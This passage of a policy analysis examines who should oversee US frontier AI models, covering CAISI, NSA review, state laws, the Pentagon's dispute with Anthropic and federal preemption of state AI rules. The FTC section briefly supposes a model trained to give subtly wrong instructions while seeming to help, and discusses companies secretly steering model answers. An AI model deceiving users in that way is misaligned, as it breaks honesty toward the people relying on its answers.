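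Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, suggested at a House hearing that the government compete with industry salaries by recruiting experts in model testing for "tours of duty". These experts would bring current knowledge, but many would expect to return to the companies they inspect.

Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work on OpenAI's models. Yet the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credit Britain's AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found fewer, or the developers may not have published what it found.

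The center had three leaders in about four months this year. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days in April before the White House removed him. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, followed him and resigned in July, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, then also became the center's acting director, a Commerce spokesperson told Axios.

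These changes coincided with a fight over which agency should lead. In May, David Sacks persuaded Trump in a last-minute call to scrap the planned order on model review, according to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who feared that AI-led attacks could severely disrupt the banks, was unhappy, as was Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The order Trump signed in June put the Treasury and the security agencies ahead of NIST.

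Some officials complained that the order assigned work CAISI was already doing to a new group, according to the Hindustan Times. A national security memorandum published the same week named security officials, but not CAISI, in its section on AI threats. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's power. A company has good reason to prefer CAISI because it is competent at testing and can't delay a release.

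Expertise counted for little in the June directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do, but Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the decision. Instead, officials and business leaders close to the president argued it out. That month, Senator Ted Budd (2026) copied a letter about CAISI to the secretaries of the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security, the White House chief of staff and the NSA director, which suggests he thought they all had a say.

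In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. If CAISI cleared a dangerous model under this arrangement, Raman, Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross could each plausibly claim that someone else was in charge.

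### The offices the states chose

California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. The office also houses the state's cybersecurity center, so the choice makes some sense, but it is organized to respond after something has gone wrong. Under SB 53, it receives the reports but has no power to decide whether a developer's framework is good enough.

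Of the three state offices, New York's new AI office has the best chance of becoming a real regulator. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which examines banks and insurers and has enforced its own cybersecurity rules on them since 2017. The department's staff know how to get records from reluctant companies, but not how to test a model for biological risk. The office can write rules. It will also charge large developers for its costs, so it could hire specialists with less money from the legislature.

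In Illinois, developers report to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The agency also regulates radiation and has its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, so it has useful experience checking complicated private facilities. SB 315 makes little use of that experience, because a private auditor does the yearly check. The attorney general enforces the law, as in the other two states.

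That arrangement gives the states a form of independence that CAISI lacks. Voters in all three elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so a governor who wants to protect an important employer can't simply order the attorney general to drop a case. The weakness is expertise, because an attorney general's ordinary lawyers can prove that a report was late, but the office would have to hire specialists to prove that it was scientifically misleading. State officials also have an economic interest in AI, particularly in California, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters, but they don't use frontier models to fight wars or spy on other countries.

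### One model under different mandates

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The model can guide a graduate student through making a dangerous virus, but it solves few hacking problems.

The NSA's benchmark measures cyber capabilities, as the order intended, so the model would score low. Its developer would have no obligations to the agency and would not even be invited to volunteer. CAISI could examine the model's knowledge of biology, but only if the developer agreed. The FTC would have a case only if the developer had misled or unfairly harmed its customers.

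An Under Secretary responsible for catastrophic risk might treat the model as one of the most dangerous in the country. The FRONTIER Act covers assistance with biological weapons that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The result would still depend on evidence, because the bill excludes information that is already publicly accessible. The developer could argue that every step is in a textbook, and a competent inspector would reply that the hard part is finding, ordering and correcting those steps.

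The state laws would also require a large developer to assess the biological risk under its framework and summarize the results, but no state official would have to decide whether the model was safe to sell.

The broader mandate also has gaps. A second model might know little biology but be able to break into small banks. If criminals used it in 60 separate attacks, each causing $20 million in damage, the total would be $1.2 billion. But the FRONTIER Act requires $1 billion in a single incident, so the attacks would probably fall outside its definition. The NSA could still designate the model, because the agency's threshold depends on hacking skill rather than the damage from one incident. If the biology model had needed only 10^24 operations to train, neither the FRONTIER Act nor the state laws would cover it.

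Making one agency responsible for every catastrophic risk would close the first gap, but that agency would need virologists, chemists, nuclear scientists and hackers. On CAISI's budget, it could afford perhaps eight of each. With so few people, it might do all four jobs worse than the NSA does one.

### Secret thresholds and public rules

If the NSA sets its threshold too low and designates models no more dangerous than last year's, a developer can complain to the agency but can't show the public what is wrong with a classified benchmark. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right enforceable in court. A lawsuit under general administrative law would probably fail too. The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that courts can review an agency's action only if it is final and has legal consequences, and a designation under a voluntary scheme formally has none.

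A threshold that is too high may be worse, because developers would be content with it and the people at risk wouldn't know to complain.

Secrecy can conceal good work as well as bad. In the 1970s the NSA worked with IBM on an encryption standard and kept the reasons for parts of its design secret. Outsiders suspected sabotage, but around 1990 two cryptographers published a new method of attack, and the design resisted it unusually well. In 2006, by contrast, NIST published a standard that included a random number generator the NSA had promoted. Because the text was public, two Microsoft researchers were able to show the next year that the generator might contain a back door. NIST withdrew it in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened the suspicion.

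Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would write rules through notice and comment, which means publishing a draft, accepting objections from anyone, and answering the important ones in the final version. People harmed by a rule could then ask a court to overturn it.

This process also makes rules harder to repeal when politics change. The Reagan administration withdrew a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, and insurers sued. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not adequately explained its decision. An Under Secretary who wanted to drop a requirement for biological testing would likewise have to give reasons that fit the evidence.

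But lawsuits are slow, and they favor those who can afford lawyers. A developer can easily show a court how an expensive rule would harm it, while a citizen who thinks the rule is too weak would struggle to prove personal injury from a disaster that hasn't happened. Lawsuits are therefore more likely to correct rules that are too strict than rules that are too lenient.

They also can't stop a superior from shaping the rule beforehand. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and under American law whoever appoints an official can normally dismiss them. A Secretary who wanted a weaker rule could ask for one in private, and the public would see only the resulting draft. Congress could require Senate confirmation, which would at least let senators question the nominee. It could also require the Secretary to publish any instruction about a particular rule or company.

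Full independence would be harder to arrange, because the Supreme Court held in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) that Congress could not protect the single director of a powerful agency from dismissal by the president. Independence is also not always desirable, since voters can punish a president for a bad decision but not an official whom nobody can remove. However, voters can hold a president accountable in this way only if they can find out who made the decision.

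### Promoting a technology and policing it

Critics of several of these candidates argue that an agency that promotes or uses a technology should not decide whether it is safe. Officials who have promised growth will be reluctant to announce a danger that would slow it. According to Transformer, some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense departments because Commerce's main mission is economic growth. The House bill that would raise CAISI's budget also calls for a study of moving it out of NIST.

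The Atomic Energy Commission is the best-known precedent. A 1954 law required it to encourage private companies to build nuclear reactors, license those reactors, and protect the public from them. In the early 1970s it held long hearings on whether emergency cooling systems would prevent a meltdown, and some scientists from its own laboratories testified that they doubted its standards. Critics concluded that the commission had played down safety problems to keep the industry growing.

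In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC. Licensing and safety went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), while research and weapons went to an agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

The split did not immediately produce a good regulator, because an agency's legal duties are easier to change than its staff's habits. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, which had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff.

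Unlike civilian reactors, the weapons plants stayed outside the NRC's authority, and the Energy Department largely policed itself. In 1989, FBI and environmental agents raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs. The contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Civilian reactors had problems too, and Cold War secrecy and urgency explain some of the difference. Still, the record suggests that even an imperfect outside regulator was better than none.

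Separation may also make an agency too cautious. An agency with no responsibility for a technology's benefits takes the blame for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity. Congress evidently thought the NRC had become too cautious, and in 2024 directed it to update its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

The AEC precedent counts against some popular proposals. The FRONTIER Act would put its regulator in a department that promotes AI exports, much as the AEC both promoted and licensed reactors. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the job to the Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's research and weapons work and now wants AI for its own laboratories. But the precedent has a limit. Congress could move the power to refuse a license out of the AEC because the AEC already had it, while CAISI has no such power and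 would not gain it by moving to another department.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows what can happen when a customer also has security powers. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and later insisted that it be available for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

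On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. Formal notice followed on March 4. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic and stopped other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon also wanted Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, which Anthropic called a contradiction.

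The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and the lawsuits have gone in opposite directions. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim" and says the government had told defense contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that the judge found the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

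On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security functions. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not dispute the California ruling but thought this statute did not require a bad motive on Anthropic's part. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but does not ban Claude from the rest of the government.

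Anthropic asked the appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, including before the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to any government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The administration opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December.

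The Pentagon has a reasonable argument. A commander needs to know that a tool will work when lives depend on it, and any customer may refuse to buy a product with restrictions it dislikes. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticizes the California decision for discounting the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. The America First Policy Institute, which published his response, is sympathetic to the administration, but the concern is real. Still, the designation was not a safety inspection, because officials were assessing whether Claude was reliable for the military rather than whether it might endanger the public.

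The case matters for choosing an inspector because a safety regulator would normally welcome built-in limits on autonomous killing, while the Pentagon treated them as a defect. The NSA belongs to the same department, and its director decides which models are covered frontier models after consulting other Pentagon officials where appropriate. An NSA evaluator might be fair to Anthropic's next model, but the company would have reason to worry, and with a secret benchmark the NSA would have no way to reassure anyone else.

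The appeals court's approach also suggests that lawsuits are a weak check on security agencies. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want judges managing the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict. According to Anthropic's petition, the majority later excused missing procedural steps because taking them would not have changed Hegseth's decision. If other courts took that view, a right to be heard would help companies least when officials had already made up their minds.

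### Who has the necessary knowledge

Defenders of a security-led system reply that an independent civilian office would lack classified knowledge of weapons and foreign attack plans. Without it, they argue, an evaluator might mistake a harmless answer for a dangerous one and overlook a real threat.

This argument is largely right for nuclear weapons. Federal law restricts information about their design even if a private person works it out independently, so an ordinary contractor can't legally build a realistic test. The argument is weaker for hacking, as AISI's work with a private security company showed.

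The argument for relying on specialist knowledge doesn't always favor the NSA. The Energy Department knows much more about nuclear weapons, and expertise in dangerous pathogens is spread among military, homeland security and health laboratories. The same argument makes it harder to justify a review that tests only for hacking.

The agency with the knowledge does not have to make the decision. In 2024, CAISI's predecessor set up a task force of the NSA, the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI for national security risks. Britain has gone further by appointing a former chief AI officer of GCHQ as interim director of AISI, according to Transformer. The NRC uses some classified information about threats to regulate civilian reactors, but publishes most of its rules.

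Congress could organize oversight of frontier AI in the same way. Security agencies would design and run the classified tests, and a civilian regulator would decide how to respond to the results under published rules. The regulator could publish a rule restricting any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, while keeping the test questions secret. A developer could challenge the rule in public and the test result before a judge who can read classified evidence.

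The federal appeals court in D.C. required something similar in a foreign-investment case, *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014). It ruled that a Chinese-owned company forced to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond. The court did not require the government to disclose classified evidence, and the president kept his power to order the sale.

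This division of labor would still depend on the security agencies' honesty. A regulator that receives only a score can't tell whether the NSA has left out a flaw it hopes to exploit, so some of the regulator's own staff would need clearances and access to the full tests. CAISI would have trouble paying for many such staff on its present budget.

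## What the president, agencies and courts can do to state laws without Congress

Developers of frontier models must obey state laws unless federal law displaces them. President Trump has been trying to displace some state AI laws since December 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14365. His administration has since joined a lawsuit, proposed a new reading of consumer protection law and threatened to withhold broadband money. So far, none of this appears to have relieved any frontier developer of its duties under state law.

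### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", so they override state laws that conflict with them. This is called preemption, and courts recognize three forms of it: express, field and conflict.

In express preemption, Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it displaces. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives the example of airlines, whose prices, routes and services Congress barred states from regulating. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, has such a clause. If Congress passed it, a judge would mainly have to decide from the clause's wording whether it covers, say, Illinois' yearly audit requirement.

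A court can infer field preemption without such a clause when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it has left no room for the states. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the federal government occupied the field of nuclear safety, though it let California block new reactors for economic reasons. If Congress created a commission to license frontier models and wrote detailed rules for their training, security and release, a court might similarly exclude state safety rules. Congress has passed nothing like that, so a developer has no basis for arguing field preemption.

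Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both the federal and the state law. If a federal rule made developers keep the results of biological tests secret and California made them publish a summary of those results, the state rule would fail. Conflict preemption also applies when a company could obey both laws but the state law would be an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. This second kind, called obstacle preemption, is harder to predict because judges have to decide what Congress's purpose was and how much interference is too much.

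### Why a voluntary review displaces so little

The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 is a weak basis for conflict preemption because a developer can easily take part in it and still comply with state laws. For example, a developer could give the NSA a model on October 1, pass the model to trusted partners on October 31, and publish its California transparency report the same day.

The Supreme Court rejected a stronger claim of conflict in *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963). California barred avocados with less than 8 percent oil, including some that met the federal test for maturity. The Court held that federal law did not preempt California's rule, because growers could satisfy both governments by leaving the fruit on the tree longer.

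Federal secrecy rules are harder to reconcile with state disclosure laws. If the NSA tells a developer that its model has crossed the classified threshold, the developer can't publish this. But California's SB 53 calls for a summary of the developer's own risk assessments, and it allows redactions that protect national security or that federal law requires.

The administration could argue instead that Trump deliberately chose a voluntary scheme and that state mandates defeat its purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit claiming that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had intentionally let carmakers choose among safety devices. But those regulators had issued a binding standard under an act of Congress, and section 3 of Trump's order rests on no comparable statute. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Court said that the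 Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not the preferences of federal officers.

The president generally can't override state law without Congress, and foreign policy is the main exception. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose Holocaust-era policies, because it interfered with the president's approach to settling those claims through agreements with Germany and other countries. A similar agreement with other countries on frontier models might threaten a state disclosure law more than Executive Order 14409 does. But the Court read this power narrowly in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), when it refused to let President Bush use a memorandum to bind Texas's courts.

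### Executive Order 14365 and its deadlines

*Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock 2025) points out that Executive Order 14365 does not preempt any state law or claim to, but instructs officials to look for ways to preempt them. A leaked draft criticized SB 53 by name and mocked the idea of catastrophic risk from AI, but the version Trump signed names only a Colorado law on discrimination. Bullock thought this change made an attack on SB 53 "merely probable" instead of virtually certain.

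The text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives most of the officials a deadline.

| Instruction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general: form a task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | Formed January 9; the Justice Department joined a suit against Colorado in April |
| Commerce: list "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Unclear whether Commerce has published it |
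| Commerce: deny some broadband funds to states on the list | March 11, 2026 | No guidance by September 30 |
| All agencies: consider similar conditions on other grants | None | No overall result announced |
| FCC: consider a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce's list | Unclear whether the FCC has begun |
| FTC: explain when its statute preempts state laws | March 11, 2026 | Proposed July 1, not final |

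A late list delays two other parts of the order. Commerce needs the list to decide which states lose broadband money, and the FCC's deadline starts only when Commerce publishes it.

Trump also asked his advisers for a legislative proposal, which the White House released in March. The proposal has no legal force unless Congress enacts it.

### The suits over Colorado's AI Act

The attorney general's memo creating the AI Litigation Task Force listed three grounds for suing states, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations override it, or that it is illegal for some other reason. The task force has little basis for the second argument, since few federal regulations cover AI development.

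Bullock expected "slim pickings" for the task force because a company burdened by a preempted law could sue on its own, and in December 2025 he knew of no such suit against the most notable state AI laws. A company filed one four months later, but the law it challenged was not a frontier law.

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions such as hiring and health care. It required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". On April 9, 2026, xAI, which makes the Grok models, asked a federal court to block the law before it took effect on June 30. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), xAI's main claims were that Colorado was forcing it to change what Grok says to fit the state's view of fairness, and that the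 law reached far beyond Colorado because it applied to any system affecting even one resident.

The Justice Department asked to join the case two weeks later, and the court agreed. The department argued that Colorado was violating the Equal Protection Clause by compelling and authorizing discrimination based on race, sex and other characteristics. The claim that Colorado authorized discrimination presumably referred to the law's exemption for AI used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

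No court ruled on these arguments before Colorado changed the law. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes it as a lighter framework focused on disclosure.

It's hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed to the rewrite, which the administration could count as a victory. Polis had criticized the original law since signing it and, according to Bullock, supported broad federal preemption to get rid of it. California's and New York's governors have shown no similar regret about their frontier laws.

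Courts generally don't rule on statutes that no longer exist, so the case set no precedent for other states. The Justice Department's argument would be of little use against SB 53, because a duty to publish a safety framework doesn't classify people by race or sex. xAI's arguments about speech and interstate commerce are easier to reuse.

### Broadband money

Bullock considers federal funding the part of the order most likely to influence states. In 2021 Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which has $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet. About $21 billion remains after states' planned construction projects. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws are to lose access to that program's money for purposes other than construction, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

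States are still waiting to learn what that means. *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that on September 3 the Commerce Department office that runs the program again postponed guidance on these funds. That guidance will have to name the states that lose money because of their AI laws. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of senators was still asking for the guidance at the end of September. New Hampshire alone has nearly $200 million at stake.

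The delay has weakened the threat because, while every state is waiting, a legislature would get no money for repealing its AI law.

The Supreme Court set out the rules for conditions on federal grants in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), which let Congress withhold 5 percent of some highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. A condition must be clear enough that states know what they are agreeing to. It must also relate to the purpose of the money and leave states a real choice, and it must not induce them to act unconstitutionally.

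An AI condition on BEAD money would have trouble meeting the first two of these rules. The federal government allotted the money in June 2023, two and a half years before Trump's order called for this condition. The order tries to connect AI laws to broadband by arguing that a patchwork of such laws threatens broadband projects. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, because a law requiring an AI developer to publish safety plans doesn't stop anyone from laying cable.

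States would have more trouble proving coercion. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court ruled that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid funding, which made up over 10 percent of an average state's budget. A one-time sum for telehealth and job training is much smaller.

A more basic objection is that Congress never told Commerce to withhold broadband money over AI laws, whereas Congress itself imposed the drinking-age condition. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island struck down a similar effort by the Transportation Department to make grant recipients help enforce immigration law. The court found that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause.

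The BEAD statute is less favorable to states than the laws in that case. It exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual administrative procedure rules, and in lawsuits brought under it, courts can overturn those decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could reply that this limit doesn't cover a claim that Commerce exceeded the statute, because such a claim doesn't arise under it. Bullock thinks they would have a decent chance but doesn't predict the result.

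Even an unlawful funding condition could discourage states from passing AI laws if a lawsuit over it took years. It would put the least pressure on states that already have frontier laws, such as California and New York, which can afford to lose the money. A rural state with a small budget may decide that a new AI law isn't worth the risk. The threat didn't stop New York from finishing its amendments to the RAISE Act or Illinois from enacting SB 315 after the order.

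Other grants could eventually matter more. The federal government gives state and local governments about $1 trillion a year, and agencies have discretion over more than a quarter of it. Under the order, an agency may ask a state to promise not to enforce its AI law while it receives a grant. The legality of such a condition would depend on the statute authorizing each grant, so states might have to litigate many separate cases.

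### The FCC's missing authority

An FCC disclosure standard would challenge SB 53 and the RAISE Act most directly, because it would cover the same subject. A valid federal regulation can preempt state law just as a federal statute can. But the FCC needs authority from Congress to issue one, and the Communications Act lets it regulate telecommunications services, which don't include AI models.

The FCC has sometimes interpreted its powers broadly. Courts are now less receptive to this, since the Supreme Court has stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes and expects clear permission from Congress for decisions of major importance. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption, as calling an attempt to do it through the Communications Act "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Such pessimism from a supporter of preemption suggests that the plan has little promise.

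### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC at least has a relevant statute, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. These are claims, omissions or practices likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. On July 1, 2026, the commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a new application of Section 5.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) explains the FTC's reasoning. AI companies have told customers, directly or by implication, that their systems try to answer accurately. A company that secretly steers answers toward another goal, such as correcting "historical injustices", may therefore be deceiving them. Ordinary mistakes don't count as deception. A company can avoid liability by telling users about the steering, but a line buried in its terms of service may not be enough.

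By the FTC's reasoning, if secretly distorting a model's answers is deceptive, a state that makes a company distort them is requiring what federal law forbids. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) says Colorado's law appears to "coerce" companies into altering outputs and calls such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

The preemption argument is weak where it relies on secrecy, because Colorado never told companies to hide anything. A company could change its model's answers, tell users it had done so, and comply with both laws. The original act also prohibited only discrimination that was already unlawful, and as Bullock notes, nothing in it clearly required a false answer. The FTC could instead claim obstacle preemption, arguing that the state makes hidden distortion more likely. That would stretch a rule against misleading customers into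 a limit on any state law that influences a model's answers.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, argues that the FTC can't preempt state laws by policy statement. EPIC adds in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that a company is more likely to deceive consumers by ignoring state protections than by following them. Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited*, is also skeptical of the agency's power to preempt state laws. As far as Bullock can tell, the FTC has never before used the ban on deceptive practices to displace state civil rights or consumer protection laws.

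Courts would probably not defer to the statement either. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the FDA's announcement that its approval of drug labels preempted certain state lawsuits. The judges looked at what Congress had written and allowed the lawsuit.

Other critics say the policy would violate the First Amendment. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) argues that no "unaltered" model exists for a company to return to, because every developer chooses what its model learns and which answers it prefers. The three groups compare the policy to a federal agency ordering newspapers to carry a disclaimer if their editors put ideology ahead of accuracy. They also warn that a future commission could use the same power to police what models say about vaccines or climate science. The FTC would likely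 reply that the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims. That argument works against a company that lied about a specific feature, but it is less convincing when officials must decide which answer to a political question is accurate.

The FTC accepted comments on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) until July 31. According to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem*, the agency has not said when it might adopt a final version. The statement was still a proposal on November 29, when Broadband Breakfast published *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

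Even a final FTC statement would have little effect on the frontier laws. Suppose a developer wants to stop its model from helping anyone grow a dangerous virus. It could train the model to refuse openly, or to give subtly wrong instructions while seeming to help. The FTC might plausibly call the second method deceptive. But SB 53 lets the developer choose the safeguard, so it can use the first method and satisfy both California and the FTC.

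### Interstate commerce and the price of pork

Companies and the Justice Department can also attack state laws without relying on any federal AI rule. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not unduly interfere with it even when Congress has done nothing. Lawyers call this inference the dormant Commerce Clause. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz promoted an argument based on it in September 2025. Applied to frontier models, the argument runs roughly as follows:

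1. A state may not place an excessive burden on interstate commerce.
2. A developer builds a frontier model once and sells it nationwide, so one state's rules affect the whole market.
3. The burden of those rules clearly exceeds their benefits to the state's own residents.
4. The rules are therefore unconstitutional.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a general rule that states may not control business practices beyond their borders. Pork producers had challenged California's ban on the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. California produces almost no pork, so nearly all the cost of changing farms fell on other states. The Court rejected the producers' rule because states regulate products all the time in ways that affect distant manufacturers. Its earlier cases had mainly condemned laws that favored local businesses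 over outsiders.

The frontier laws don't favor in-state companies. California's law applies to developers wherever they are, and several of the largest are Californian. The New York and Illinois laws burden mostly out-of-state companies, as California's pork law did, but they don't exempt local rivals. A frontier model's national reach is therefore not enough to make these laws unconstitutional.

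The remaining claim, about costs and benefits, rests on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). In *Pike*, Arizona tried to make a grower pack its cantaloupes inside the state so that they would carry Arizona's name. The Court ruled that even a law that treats everyone alike is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

A developer could still ask a court to apply the *Pike* test and weigh SB 53's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. Five justices in *Ross* voted to reject the pork producers' *Pike* claim, but they did not agree on a reason, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh counted six who still accepted the test. Bullock reads *Ross* as generally limiting dormant Commerce Clause challenges to laws that discriminate against other states, which is therefore slightly too simple.

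It would have one good argument, because *Pike* refers to local benefits. If SB 53 cost developers $100 million a year and guarded against a disaster that would do $1 trillion in damage, it would have to lower the yearly chance of that disaster by one in 10,000 for its national benefits to cover its cost. But only about 12 percent of Americans live in California. If the damage were spread evenly across the population, the law would have to lower the chance by about one in 1,200 for the benefits to Californians alone to cover the cost.

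Nobody knows whether the true reduction is above or below that figure, and that doubt favors the state because the burden must be "clearly excessive". In *Pike*, the Supreme Court distinguished Arizona's rule from safety laws, which courts have traditionally left to the states, and in *Ross* Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that such policy choices usually belong to voters and their representatives. A judge would also hesitate to find a heavy burden because the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53 required them. Developers could answer that the law therefore achieves little, but a small benefit doesn't make a small burden clearly excessive.

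The challenge would be strongest if states imposed contradictory duties. If New York required developers to publish a test result that Illinois required them to keep secret, no one could legally sell the same model in both states. The current laws don't conflict like this. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours for New York will normally meet California's 15-day limit too. Illinois' compulsory audit is more expensive than anything in the other two laws, so it would probably face the most serious *Pike* claim, but it would still have a good chance of surviving.

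### Making companies describe their own risks

The First Amendment is a more promising basis for a lawsuit, because it limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. In the order, Trump told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that violate it by compelling disclosures.

Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are fairly lenient when a state requires a business to disclose plain facts about its products. They are stricter when a business has to express an opinion on a controversial subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California found that the state had probably gone too far by requiring social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

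A developer could argue that a catastrophic risk assessment is also a contested opinion, since experts disagree sharply about how likely such disasters are. California could answer that it doesn't tell developers what to conclude, and that their tests and security measures are facts about a product that might injure people. The state seems to have the better case, but it could lose. The duty to report stolen model weights would be the easiest to defend, because whether a theft happened is a matter of fact.

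## What Congress could preempt: ceilings, floors and moratoria

A federal statute can displace state laws directly, which Executive Order 14365 can't do. Since 2025, members of Congress have proposed several ways to preempt state AI laws. The proposals differ mainly in which state laws would survive and what federal rules, if any, would apply instead.

### From a moratorium to a floor

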